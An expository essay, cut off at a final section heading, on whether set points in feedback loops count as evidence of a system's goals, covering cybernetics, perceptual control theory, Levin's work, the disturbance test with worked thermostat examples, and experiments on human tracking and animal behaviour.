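# Set points as evidence of a system's goals, and how to find the goals of unfamiliar agents

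## What a set point is and why it is taken as evidence of a goal

A set point is the value at which a regulating system makes no correction. A room thermostat set to 20 °C, for example, turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. The idea belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which took shape in the 1940s. Engineers and physiologists use it routinely and without controversy. Some researchers in psychology and biology go further and hold that a goal is a set point. On this view, an investigator can discover a system's goals by experiment, by finding which quantities the system senses, compares with a stored value and acts to restore. If they are right, the same methods apply to a person, a flatworm, a robot or a clump of cells.

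### The feedback loop

A simple example is a heater whose output rises as the room falls further below the set temperature. (Most household thermostats only switch a boiler on and off, so the temperature varies within a narrow band, but the principle is the same.) The room's temperature is the regulated variable, the quantity that the system keeps near some value by counteracting whatever pushes it away. A sensor measures the temperature, and the device compares the sensor's signal with the set point, also called the reference. The difference between the two is the error. The error drives the effector, the part through which the system changes the regulated variable, which here is the heater. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the heater turns down. A disturbance is any influence on the temperature other than the heater, such as an open window or a crowd of guests.

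Engineers call the feedback negative because the output reduces the error that produced it. If one connection were reversed so that warmth turned the heater up, even the smallest deviation would grow until some part failed.

How well the loop works depends largely on its gain, the amount of correcting output it produces per unit of error. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes the loop with two equations that hold at the same time. In slightly simplified form, with an accurate sensor, they are:

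output = O × (r − p)

p = F × output + d

Here r is the set point, p the sensed temperature, O the gain, F the warming that one unit of output produces, and d the disturbance, which for a room is the temperature it would have with the heater off. The temperature drives the heater while the heater drives the temperature, so one has to solve the equations together. Writing G for the product O × F, the gain around the whole loop, the result is:

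p = [G / (1 + G)] × r + [1 / (1 + G)] × d

If a heating system has a set point of 20 °C and a loop gain of 9, a room that would be 10 °C unheated settles at 19 °C. If someone opens a window and the unheated temperature drops to 5 °C, the room falls only to 18.5 °C, so a five-degree disturbance moves it by half a degree. With a loop gain of 99, the same disturbance would move it by only 0.05 °C. Because this simple loop settles near its set point and not exactly on it, an investigator who takes the resting temperature as the set point will be slightly wrong. Marken notes that a system with higher loop gain must respond more slowly to work properly. In a shower at the end of a long pipe, for example, a bather who turns the tap hard before the last adjustment has arrived will be alternately scalded and chilled.

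The loop controls the variable it senses rather than its own actions, which vary as much as disturbances require. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, illustrates this with a car's cruise control. The device senses only speed, yet it opens the throttle by about the right amount for hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer. Someone who recorded only the throttle or the fuel consumption would see irregular behaviour with no obvious point, because the regularity is in the speed.

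The most familiar regulation of this sort in living things is homeostasis, which keeps an internal variable near a stable value by correcting deviations from it. The standard examples are body temperature, blood sugar and blood acidity. Allostasis changes set points, or acts in advance, to meet predicted needs. A rise in blood pressure before a race starts, when the muscles do not yet need the extra blood, would be an example. Physiologists dispute how much the newer term, allostasis, adds to homeostasis.

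### From purpose to set points

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) showed how to explain an action by its goal without making a later event the cause of an earlier one. Such explanations had long looked suspect because they seem to do exactly that. A target-seeking torpedo steers by signals it receives now, which depend on the difference between where it is heading and where the target is. That present difference, rather than the later hit, causes the torpedo to turn.

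Rosenblueth and his co-authors divided behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, and called it "operationally largely meaningless". Their narrower term was "teleological", for behaviour controlled by the error, which is the gap between the object's present state and the final state that one takes to be its purpose. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require this kind of control, which is negative feedback, but they also counted a frog's snap at a fly, which is too quick for its eyes to guide, as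 purposeful behaviour without feedback.

Marken thinks the 1943 scheme counts too much behaviour as purposeful, and he uses an example from William James to explain why. Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card in their path stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. Moving toward an end therefore doesn't prove purpose, and one has to see what happens when something gets in the way. This objection is fair to the scheme's broad definition of purposeful behaviour. It is less fair to the narrower definition, which requires steering by an error signal that the filings lack, and the scheme would probably class their movement as passive anyway.

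The paper's method has lasted, as has its definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed studying an object's output and how it relates to the input, without considering the object's internal structure, and they applied this to both machines and animals. Their most striking evidence was that machines and animals can fail in the same way. A light-seeking machine with poorly damped feedback overshoots, corrects too hard and swings more and more widely. A patient with cerebellar disease does the same when carrying a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

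None of this identifies the quantities that matter to a system. In the early 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described what he called essential variables, which are so closely tied to survival and to one another that a marked change in any of them sooner or later upsets the rest. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby thought an experimenter who knew no physiology could find the essential variables by starting animals of one species from many different states. The animal would recover from large changes in some variables, while large changes in the essential ones would lead to greater and greater deviations until it had become something quite different from what it was.

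Ashby defined survival as keeping every essential variable within its limits, and adaptive behaviour as whatever does this. For example, an experienced cat on a cold day sits at the distance from the fire that keeps its skin moderately warm, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down, so the feedback loop includes the room as well as the cat. Ashby's limits define a range rather than a single value, as in much biological regulation. A variable can also be regulated without being essential, like the temperature a thermostat controls. Ashby used the phrase "goal-seeking" more broadly than most later writers, applying it to any stable system, including a pendulum.

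William T. Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, applied the control loop to all human and animal behaviour in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, the founding text of perceptual control theory. His main change was to put the set point, or reference signal, inside the organism. In the engineers' diagrams, an operator sets it from outside by pressing a button or turning a dial. Nobody can set a human driver's target speed this way. He may see the speed limit drop and still accelerate, because the traffic has thinned or because he wants to annoy his passenger. Powers also arranged the loops in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher loop serves as the set point of a lower one, and devised a procedure that disturbs variables to find out which ones an organism controls. In *Terminology of purposive behavior*, a message to a mailing list, Powers (1993) wrote that goal,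 purpose, intention, desire and a dozen similar words all cluster around one concept, which control theory calls the reference signal.

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, is currently the most active defender of the idea. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) sets out a framework (TAME) for comparing very different kinds of minds. It treats goals "in the cybernetic sense" as one of the things all agents share, and homeostasis as the smallest component of agency. In this framework, a single cell that compares its state with a set point and adjusts already has that component. Allostasis develops from homeostasis as small, local loops combine into systems that can measure and remember larger states. Levin also applies the idea to anatomy. A salamander's limb, cut at any position, grows back by the right amount and then stops. He takes the form of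 the complete limb to be the set point, so the regulated variable is not a single number, as it is in a thermostat.

Levin answers the objection that thermostats have no goals by arguing that full-blown goals must have evolved from minimal versions, and that a simple homeostatic circuit is the best candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This argument makes it likely that human goals have simpler precursors, but it leaves open whether those precursors should also be called goals.

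Levin has since defined these terms more precisely with the bioethicist David Resnik. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and a goal as an outcome, event or situation that an agent promotes. These definitions are circular on their own, but Levin and Resnik add that a significant agent runs a control loop, in which it takes measurements, compares them with a set point and acts to reduce the error. The agent need not succeed, so a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it spontaneously aborts. A thermostat qualifies, unlike a lump of granite, because it persists and can reach its set temperature from different starting points.

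A system has the goal of keeping a variable at some value if it senses that variable, or something that varies with it; compares what it senses with a value that it holds or generates; and uses its effectors to reduce the difference, even when disturbances push the variable away. The set point specifies the goal. Investigators usually have to infer it because they seldom see the comparison take place. They see that the variable hardly changes when a disturbance should have changed it, and that the effectors' activity changes to offset the disturbance.

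The claim is that a set point is evidence of a goal. The converse, that every goal is a set point, is much stronger. Levin and Resnik's own list of goals casts doubt on it, because the list includes maximising information, and a pure maximiser has no value at which it stops correcting.

Saying that a cell has a goal in the cybernetic sense leaves open whether the cell is conscious. Levin and Resnik count consciousness, and the ability to think about one's own thinking, among the capacities that an agent may or may not have, and they keep the word "purpose" for agents that can reflect on their goals.

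### Function, designer's purpose and training objective

In ordinary speech, people also call several other things goals. One is function, which is roughly what a part or trait does that explains why it is there. A polar bear's white fur functions to conceal the bear, but the fur doesn't sense or correct anything. Levin and Resnik decline to define the word because it has too many meanings for a strict rule to cover.

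A designer's purpose is different from a goal of the machine itself. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) illustrates this with a clock, a gun and a torpedo. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed toward any final condition. A gun serves the purpose of whoever holds it, and can just as well be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal of its own because the feedback loop is inside the machine. Even when a machine has such a loop, its set point may be for a different variable from the one the designer cared about. If a builder wants a comfortable living room but puts the thermostat in a draughty hall, the system regulates the temperature of the hall. Experiments on the system would reveal that goal, but not the builder's aim of a comfortable living room.

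Learned systems, such as neural networks, get their behaviour from training rather than explicit rules, so they also have a training objective, which is the reward or loss used to train them. The training program computes this quantity and adjusts the network to improve it, but the network may never sense it and may end up regulating some other variable, or none. Similarly, if a factory kept only the thermostat designs that drew few complaints, it would be selecting for few complaints, but each thermostat would still regulate temperature.

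### The appeal for students of unfamiliar agents

Levin is interested in systems whose goals can't be learned in the usual ways, by asking them, looking at their organs, or reasoning from their relatives. He expects bioengineers to produce many beings with no evolutionary history to explain their abilities, including hybrots, which are robots coupled to living brain tissue. He argues that composition and origin will then no longer be good enough guides to agency. A set point does not depend on either. The feedback loop that maintains it is defined by what its parts do, so it can consist of nerves, wires or software. An experimenter can also change a variable and see whether the system counteracts the change, without sharing a language with it. Levin and Resnik therefore extend their approach to ant colonies, economies, artificially intelligent machines and alien life.

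One of Levin's favourite cases shows both the appeal and the difficulty of treating a set point as evidence of a goal. Planarian flatworms lose their heads in a solution of barium, which blocks the potassium channels in their cells, and then grow new heads that barium does not harm, after changing the activity of relatively few genes. Planarians do not meet barium in the wild, so an observer could describe the end state, a worm with a working head, without being able to say beforehand how the worm would reach it. But the recovery alone does not show that the worm holds a stored target. Levin suggests that the cells may treat barium as a kind of stress their ancestors often met, which would make the solution less novel than it looks.

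Finding a system's set point is also useful in practice, because an engineer who can rewrite it need not know how the system will reach the new value, just as people can turn up the heating without understanding the boiler. Levin wants claims about goals to be useful in this way. He refuses to say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of what the flask knows predicts its behaviour better than thermodynamics does. He and Resnik also concede that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer. An experimenter who finds no goal may have changed the wrong variable.

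The tests have a natural order. An investigator first disturbs a suspected variable and looks for a response that cancels the disturbance. She then interferes with the sensor or the stored target to rule out passive stability, such as a ball settling back to the bottom of a bowl. If the resting value drifts, she has to determine whether the set point has moved or the regulator is failing. With an alien, engineered or hybrid system, she also has to choose which variables to measure and where the system ends, and then compare rival goals that would produce the same behaviour. Neural networks come next, and the question of whether regulation is enough for having a goal comes last.

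## Testing what a system regulates by disturbing it

The disturbance test measures how strongly a system resists a push on one of its variables. Perceptual control theorists call it the Test for the Controlled Variable. Its steps are:

1. Propose a variable that the system might be regulating and that it could sense.
2. Predict how far a particular push would move the variable if nothing opposed the push.
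3. Apply the push, preferably in both directions and at several strengths.
4. Compare the actual movement with the prediction. If they are about the same, the system is probably not regulating the variable.
5. If the variable moves much less than predicted, find the action that opposed the push, and check that it grows and shrinks as the push does.
6. Repeat the procedure with rival variables, using pushes that affect one rival and not another.

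Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, uses the example of a beaver that builds a dam, perhaps to silence the sound of running water. An experimenter could test this by playing that sound through a loudspeaker near the dam. If the noise stays loud, the beaver isn't regulating it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise dies away, the hypothesis remains plausible. Beavers might instead regulate the depth of the pond. A real leak can't distinguish between these hypotheses because it both lowers the water and makes noise, but a loudspeaker makes the noise without lowering the water. Marken notes that nobody had run the test systematically on beavers, though observations suggest that sound is one of several things they regulate.

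A variable that passes this test is still only a candidate for what the system regulates. Later pushes may move it, and even a weight on a spring resists a push without sensing anything.

### A worked example

The heated room with a set point of 20 °C and a loop gain of 9 shows what the results look like in numbers. If the heater's output, o, is measured in degrees of warming, the loop equations become q = d + o and o = 9 × (20 − q), where q is the room's actual temperature and d is again its temperature with the heater off. Solving them for four values of d gives:

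| Temperature with heater off (d) | Warming by heater (o) | Actual temperature (q) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 27 | 17 |
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

When the weather raises d from −10 to 10, an unregulated room would warm by 20 degrees. This room warms by only two because the heater's contribution falls by 18.

When d is zero, the room rests at 18 °C and the heater is still supplying 18 degrees of warming. Its output reaches zero only at the set point, 20 °C. The investigator can find the set point without waiting for a warm day. In the first three rows, the output falls by nine for each degree the room warms, and a line through those points reaches zero at 20 °C. The slope of the line also gives the gain.

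Some regulators keep increasing their output as long as any error remains. They settle exactly on the set point with the effector still running, so the investigator should look for the value of the regulated variable at which the output stops changing.

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) defines the reference value as the value of the input when no disturbance is acting, which would be 18 °C in this example. The gap between this value and the point of zero output shrinks as the gain rises, and Powers estimated that his human subjects had a loop gain of at least 30. He also recommended finding the point of zero output directly. If a rat is pressing a lever for food, for example, the experimenter adds free food at a rising rate until the rat stops pressing.

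### The stability factor

Outside textbook examples, disturbances vary all the time, so it is easier to compare the spread of a variable with the spread it should have had. Powers first supposed that the system's output had nothing to do with the disturbance. The variances of two unrelated influences add, so their sum is the variance one would expect in an unregulated variable. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The stability factor is usually written:

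S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

If the system isn't regulating the variable, the two variances are about equal and S is near zero. A positive S means the system's actions make the disturbance worse, and a negative S means they counteract it. In the first three rows of the table, the variances are 66.7 for the disturbance, 54 for the output and 0.67 for the temperature, so S is about −12.5. *Nature of Control*, an online tracking exercise, uses a simpler ratio, dividing the variation that would have occurred if the person had done nothing by the variation that did occur. Calculated from variances, the ratio for the room is 100.

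Powers tried the method on practised subjects who used a control stick to move a bar of light, the cursor, up and down a screen. A computer added a smoothly changing random disturbance to the cursor's position, which the subjects could detect only through the cursor's movement. When he asked them to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen, it typically strayed by about 2% of the full scale, and the stick's movements were a mirror image of the disturbance. S was typically between −4 and −9, so the cursor's spread was between a fifth and a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. The subjects did equally well when he let them choose a different position, so the apparatus did not determine the set point.

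He then showed them four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Each subject picked one cursor to hold still, and the calculation identified it. The other three had values of S between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

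The test can find a regulated variable only if someone has thought to test it. In another experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, and many kept two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. Suppose a subject does this perfectly with the first and fourth cursors, and all the disturbances are equally strong. Each of those two cursors, tested alone, would have an S of about −0.7, which is within the range for unregulated cursors in short runs, even though the difference between them would not vary at all. Powers counted 16 aspects of this simple display that a person could hold steady, and the stick allowed control of only one at a time.

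The movements that oppose a disturbance can also mislead an investigator. Powers changed the link between stick and cursor so that the stick had a disproportionately large effect far from the centre. The subjects' movements then followed a curve that was the inverse of the new link, and the cursor stayed as steady as before. Most of the subjects didn't notice the change. An experimenter who plotted their movements against the disturbance might have attributed the curve to the subjects rather than to the apparatus.

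Correlations mislead in a similar way. The stick's position had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the disturbance, ignoring the sign, but usually less than 0.1 with the cursor's position, even though the cursor was the subject's only source of information about how to move. Marken's conclusion that the cursor did not cause the movements goes too far, because Powers's data suggested that the stick's position depended on error accumulated over time. An accumulated total can have almost no correlation with the latest amount added to it.

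### Why watching is not enough

People usually judge what someone is trying to do by watching them. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) used a task devised by Powers to test how well this works. Two people, a demonstrator and a volunteer, stood at a whiteboard, each with a pen through one end of two rubber bands knotted together. The demonstrator moved his pen about, and the volunteer was told to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board. To do this, the volunteer had to move roughly equally and oppositely to the demonstrator, and the volunteer's pen left an elaborate drawing on the board.

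In the first study, 102 people at university open days watched a 32-second video and said what they thought the volunteer's instructions were. None was right. Some thought the volunteer was drawing a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing, and others thought the task was to copy the demonstrator or do the opposite. The second study was online, and its description of the video mentioned the knot. Of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 answered correctly. After learning the answer, 139 of the 203, about two-thirds, rated it highly believable.

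People may have missed the right answer because they were looking in the wrong place. In the third study, Willett and colleagues told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Directing attention to the knot did not help, as five people in the first group and four in the second gave the right answer. But people in the knot group reported looking at the pen almost as much as at the knot, with averages of 4.3 for the pen and 4.8 for the knot on a ten-point scale. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if observers watched only the knot.

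Willett and colleagues next modeled the volunteer as two feedback loops, one for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. At each step, the model compared the knot's position with a set point, used the gain to calculate a correction, and moved its pen part of the way toward that correction. Its only input was the knot's position, which depended partly on the demonstrator's recorded movements. After Willett and colleagues fitted the gain, slowing factor and set point for each direction, the model explained 97% of the variance in the volunteer's pen movements. It also reproduced the drawing, although its only goal was to keep the knot at the set point.

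The modellers first assumed that the set point was exactly over the dot. With this assumption, the model also explained 97% of the variance, but its typical error was 7% of the range of movement, compared with 3% for the best-fitting set point, which was off to one side. They concluded that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and held the knot where it appeared to cover the dot. The misplaced set point had not lowered the explained variance because a constant offset leaves a correlation unchanged. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) likewise fitted the set point to each person's tracking.

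The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks that the person was regulating the knot, because mirroring the demonstrator's pen would have produced almost the same movements. Willett and colleagues knew the goal because they knew the instructions. The observers who answered "do the opposite" were wrong, but the video could hardly rule out their answer. Pushing directly on the knot with a third pen could have distinguished the two goals, since someone regulating the knot would have corrected for the push, while someone mirroring the demonstrator would have ignored it.

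### Separating rival variables

In a pursuit-tracking task, a person keeps a cursor level with a target that moves up and down a screen. The person may be regulating the vertical distance between the two, which is the more obvious candidate, or the angle of the line joining them. The target's movements disturb both variables together, so good tracking is consistent with regulating either one. Changing the horizontal gap between target and cursor affects the angle but not the vertical distance.

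The person can't close that gap with the mouse, so the investigator can't look for an action that cancels the change. Instead, they build a model for each variable and see which performs more like the person. In an experiment with two participants, both tracked less accurately as the gap widened from zero to 20 centimetres. A model that regulated the angle explained an average of 99% of the variance in performance across the gaps, while a model that regulated the distance explained 51%. A given vertical error makes a smaller angle when the gap is wider, so a loop that regulates the angle corrects it less strongly.

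The distance model also fit the decline well when the modeller assumed that people fail to notice small distances and that the unnoticed range widens with the gap. However, it needed four extra adjustable values, while the angle model needed none to get the shape of the decline right. This is a reason to prefer the angle model, but it doesn't refute the distance model.

A fielder who runs to the right place to catch a ball might be regulating the ball's path across the visual field, its apparent speed or its apparent acceleration. An ordinary fly ball follows such a smooth course that good running can keep several of these steady at once, so the catch doesn't show which one the fielder is regulating. In 2004, Shaffer and colleagues used the wandering path of a Frisbee as a disturbance. Marken describes their study as something very much like the disturbance test, but in 2009 he still thought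 that nobody had done the tests needed to decide between the candidates. Shaffer, Marken and others later tested the candidates using targets with unpredictable trajectories.

The biologists Heather Bell and Sergio Pellis applied the same reasoning to rats protecting food. When another rat tries to snatch the food, the owner swerves away. The swerve could be a fixed response to being approached, or the owner could be keeping a certain distance from the robber. If the robber approaches faster or from a different angle, the distance would change if the swerve were fixed, but a rat regulating the distance would adjust its swerve to maintain it.

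*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) reports an experiment with six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. Yin's group raised the average number of presses needed for a pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster each time, and the rate at which they received pellets stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the rats were regulating the rate of food rather than the rate of pressing. But the published values are averages over all six rats, and Marken recommends testing one individual at a time. If some rats were getting more food and others less, the average could stay steady even though few of them were regulating anything.

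Powers's equations suggest a further check. A rat with high gain should press at a rate of n × (r − f), where n is the number of presses per pellet, r is the preferred rate of food and f is the rate of free food. A rat that wants four pellets a minute and has to press ten times for each should press 40 times a minute if it gets no free food. With one free pellet a minute it should press 30 times, and with four it should stop.

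Another of Yin's examples is harder to interpret. A frog whose brain has been disconnected from its spinal cord can still use a hind leg to wipe an irritant off its foreleg. If the experimenter moves the foreleg, the hind leg makes a different movement and still reaches the right spot. That rules out a fixed movement, but it doesn't show that the frog corrects errors as it wipes, because the frog could also reach the spot by sensing where its foreleg is and aiming once.

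### How the test can go wrong

A system may regulate a variable too weakly for the test to detect. If the room's heating had a loop gain of 0.5 instead of 9, changing d from −10 to 10 would take the temperature from 0 °C to 13.3 °C. The heater would cancel only a third of the disturbance's effect, which an investigator with noisy measurements might easily miss. With d at zero, the room would settle at 6.7 °C, far below the set point of 20 °C.

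An effector can also reach its limit. If the heater with a gain of 9 could supply no more than 20 degrees of warming, it would still hold the room at 18 °C when d was zero. With d at −10, the room would fall to 10 °C, and any further cooling outdoors would lower it by the same amount. An investigator who tried only severe cold would conclude that nothing was regulating the temperature. Similarly, the rats in Yin's experiment can't press fast enough to maintain their rate of food when each pellet takes too many presses. It is therefore better to start with small disturbances, then use larger ones to find where regulation fails.

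Conflicting goals are harder to spot, because the result can look like good regulation. Suppose a room has a heater set to 22 °C and a cooler set to 18 °C, each with a gain of 9. As the disturbance d goes from −10 to 10, the temperature rises only from 18.4 °C to 19.5 °C. The heating and cooling cancel at exactly 20 °C, so a test based on total output would give 20 °C as the set point. But neither device is set to 20 °C, and both have high output at that temperature. Measuring the heater and cooler separately would reveal the conflict.

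In animals and people, one goal may override another. Someone holding a very hot cup may not let go, although people normally pull away from heat. Yin attributes this to a higher loop, which has the goal of not dropping the cup and changes the set point of the lower loop. An investigator who saw only this case might wrongly conclude that the person doesn't regulate pain.

The speed of the disturbance also matters. A cuttlefish shoots out its tentacles to catch prey, and if an experimenter pulls the prey away just after the strike begins, the tentacles miss. Yin argues that this doesn't show that the cuttlefish lacks feedback, because the disturbance may just have been too abrupt, and compares the method to killing an animal to show that it can't control its body temperature. Powers kept most of his disturbances below about 0.2 cycles per second, which gave his subjects time to respond.

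During a very slow push, other influences may change while the investigator waits, or the set point may move. A short recording of a slow disturbance also contains few independent ups and downs, so an unrelated action can seem to oppose it by chance. This is one reason to use long runs, like the ten-minute runs in which Powers's unregulated cursors settled near zero.

If a disturbance moves the variable that a system is supposed to regulate, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the push was too strong or too fast, or that another goal interfered. This makes the hypothesis impossible to refute unless they say in advance how large and how fast a disturbance the system should be able to handle.

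### Critics and replies

One of Powers's early critics suggested that his subjects had memorised the disturbances, which at first rose and fell in a regular wave. Powers thought this far-fetched, since the subjects couldn't see the disturbance directly, but he switched to a random sequence that repeated only after 37,000 hours. Random disturbances matter in other tests too, because many researchers think the brain controls movement largely by predicting disturbances and calculating the necessary action beforehand. A system that did this would also hold a variable steady, so it could pass the test without correcting errors as they arose, but not for long if the disturbances were truly unpredictable.

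Other critics say that the test reveals nothing an ordinary experiment wouldn't. An experimenter can warm a thermostat's sensor, see the furnace turn down, and conclude that the thermostat regulates temperature. Marken answers that one could see the same relationship in a system that was regulating humidity. He is right that a response to heat doesn't identify the regulated variable. But the disturbance test is an ordinary experiment in most respects, because the investigator changes one thing and measures the effect on another. It adds a prediction of how far the variable would move if nothing regulated it, and a search for other variables the system might be regulating instead. Marken's claim that psychologists must choose between two incompatible methods therefore seems exaggerated, especially since Powers's own equations treat a system without feedback as the special case in which the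 loop gain is zero.

Powers (1993) blamed part of the disagreement on the engineers' diagrams in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*. He explained that behavioural scientists tended to read the arrow labelled "input", which stands for the user's setting, as a stimulus. Control theory then looked to them like the familiar idea that stimuli cause responses, with a feedback loop added.

Critics have also long questioned how much behaviour the theory covers. In 1960 Alphonse Chapanis, president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists, dismissed the control model as an oversimplified description of certain restricted aspects of human behaviour, and said he preferred to call it an analogy. Powers replied that the comparison had originally run the other way, because engineers in the 1930s had to study human controllers before they could build machines to replace them. This answers the remark about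 analogy but not the objection about scope, since all six experiments in Powers's 1978 paper used a hand-held stick and a screen.

In response to this kind of doubt, Marken cites studies of less mechanical behaviour. In one, Robertson and colleagues presented people with words that fitted or didn't fit their supposed self-image, and predicted very accurately which words they would reject. This is suggestive, but rejecting a false description is not necessarily regulation. For example, a person who is told the wrong height will correct the speaker, even though she doesn't regulate her height.

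A different objection, printed in Closed Loop (1993), a quarterly of discussions among control theorists, was that holding something steady is incompatible with top performance. A high jumper wants to go as high as possible, and a rocket that must reach Mars as fast as possible always runs its engines at full power, so the only decision is when to turn round. A control theorist could say that the jumper has a set point far above any height she can reach. Her muscles would then always work at their limit, and if someone strapped a weight to her, she would jump less high. By disturbing her jump in this way, a tester could not distinguish her from a jumper with no set point for height.

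## Ruling out passive stability by changing the sensor or the stored target

A block on a spring rests at 18 on a scale and moves one unit for every ten units of push. Pushes of −10, 0 and 10 therefore leave it at 17, 18 and 19, which match the temperatures of the heated room with a set point of 20 °C and a loop gain of 9. If an investigator treated each push as the position the block would reach unopposed, and subtracted it from the actual position, she would get 27, 18 and 9, the same as the heater's outputs. She would then calculate that the spring has a set point of 20 and a gain of 9, although it contains no sensor, target or effector.

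Passive stability is a return to rest that needs no sensing or correction. A ball in a bowl and a pendulum both have it. The disturbance test can't exclude it, because the test only compares pushes with their results. Reaching a limit sometimes reveals a regulator. Above 20 °C, for example, the heater is already off, so the room warms with the weather. But passive systems can have limits too, as when a spring runs into a stop.

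*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) contrasts a bowling ball with a mouse on a bumpy landscape. Physics and an outside view of the landscape are enough to predict where the ball will go, but predicting the mouse requires knowing how the landscape looks to it and what it wants. A thermostat falls between the two. Physics is enough to predict it, but the heated room differs from the spring because what happens next depends on a reading of the temperature as well as the temperature itself.

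### Attempts at a definition

Several theorists have tried to define goal-directed systems in a way that excludes pendulums and balls in bowls. They usually start from persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach the same end from many starting points or by many routes. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the rim and returns there after a knock, so it has both features, and a definition that excludes it needs a further condition.

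In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff added a requirement that certain parts be independent. A gunner tracking an aircraft is a simple case of his central idea, directive correlation. The aircraft's present position affects both where it will be when the shell arrives and where the gunner aims. For any position within a wide range, the gunner aims so that the shell hits. The gun and the aircraft still count as independent because the gun could point anywhere, wherever the aircraft was. The requirement excludes the ball in the bowl, because the ball's position determines the force on it.

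Directive correlation is too broad a test for set points. Shortening autumn days make some northern hares grow a white coat, and the same season brings snow. The coat then matches the ground, though no law of physics ties one colour to the other. But the hare doesn't compare its fur with the ground, and if the snow comes late, the hare is white against brown earth. Sommerhoff could accept this case because he wanted to cover biological adaptation in general. His definition also has trouble with a torpedo that steers correctly at a ship too fast to catch, because no course would produce a hit.

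In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), the philosopher Ernest Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work and combined persistence and plasticity with independence. One of his examples was the water content of the blood, which the kidneys help keep steady. General laws allow any level of kidney activity to occur with any amount of water in the blood. In a pendulum, by contrast, the displacement determines the restoring force.

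But kidney activity in a healthy animal also depends on the water in the blood, much as a spring's force depends on how far it has stretched, so independence must mean that the parts could vary separately if something disconnected them. A chemical buffer meets that condition, although it senses nothing. A chemist can mix acid, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide in any proportions, and the mixture will then absorb added acid with little change in acidity. A stricter reading would exclude a standard example of a regulator, the governor on a steam engine. Its spinning balls rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve through a rigid linkage, so their height fixes the opening of the valve.

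The biologist Daniel McShea, in *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), looks instead for something larger that surrounds an object and directs it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient much bigger than itself, so the gradient can still guide it after it has tumbled off course. McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so he can rank a marble in a bowl very low. But this gives no reason to exclude the marble altogether, since the bowl surrounds it and directs it back. His account also applies less naturally to Powers's driver, whose target speed is in his own head.

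Nagel's condition comes closest to a practical test, because it concerns what would happen if someone disconnected the parts, which an experimenter can often do.

### Interfering with the parts

The table shows how the heated room would respond to four kinds of interference. As before, d is the room's temperature with the heater off. The spring has no counterpart to the heater's power, the sensor or the dial, so its positions would stay at 17, 18 and 19 throughout.

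| Change to the room | d = −10 | d = 0 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Heater locked at 18 degrees of warming | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| Heater without power | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sensor reads 5 degrees too high | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Set point raised from 20 to 25 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 23.5 |

Locking the heater breaks the feedback loop. Nothing happens while the weather stays the same, so the investigator has to apply another disturbance, and this time the room's temperature changes by the full amount. Removing the spring would free the block in the same way, even though the block's stability is passive. A loss of stability is therefore evidence of regulation only if the effector still works but is disconnected from the sensor. This is hard to arrange in animals, where cutting a nerve may disable the muscle it serves.

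Removing the energy supply distinguishes a regulator from a ball in a bowl, but not from every system that lacks a sensor. A table-tennis ball hovering in the upward stream of a hairdryer returns to the middle of the stream after a tap and falls when the power goes off, yet nothing senses where it is. Removing an organism's energy supply also stops nearly everything else it does, so the loss of one stable variable is weak evidence that the organism was regulating it.

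Making the sensor misread is a more specific test. If the sensor reads 5 degrees too high when d is zero, the heater turns down and the room settles at 13.5 °C instead of 18 °C, even though the windows and the weather haven't changed. This test can't be run on the hovering ball, because nothing separate from the ball's height carries information about it.

The size of the shift also depends on the loop's gain. If the sensor reads too high by e, a loop with gain G lowers the variable by G / (1 + G) × e, and if it reads too low, the loop raises the variable by the same amount. For a reading 5 degrees too high, the variable falls by 4.5 degrees with a gain of 9 but only 1.7 degrees with a gain of 0.5. If the gain calculated from the shift matches the gain from the disturbance test, both experiments have probably found the same loop. The absence of a shift is less informative, because the system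 may have other sensors that the investigator has left alone.

### Heating and cooling the hypothalamus

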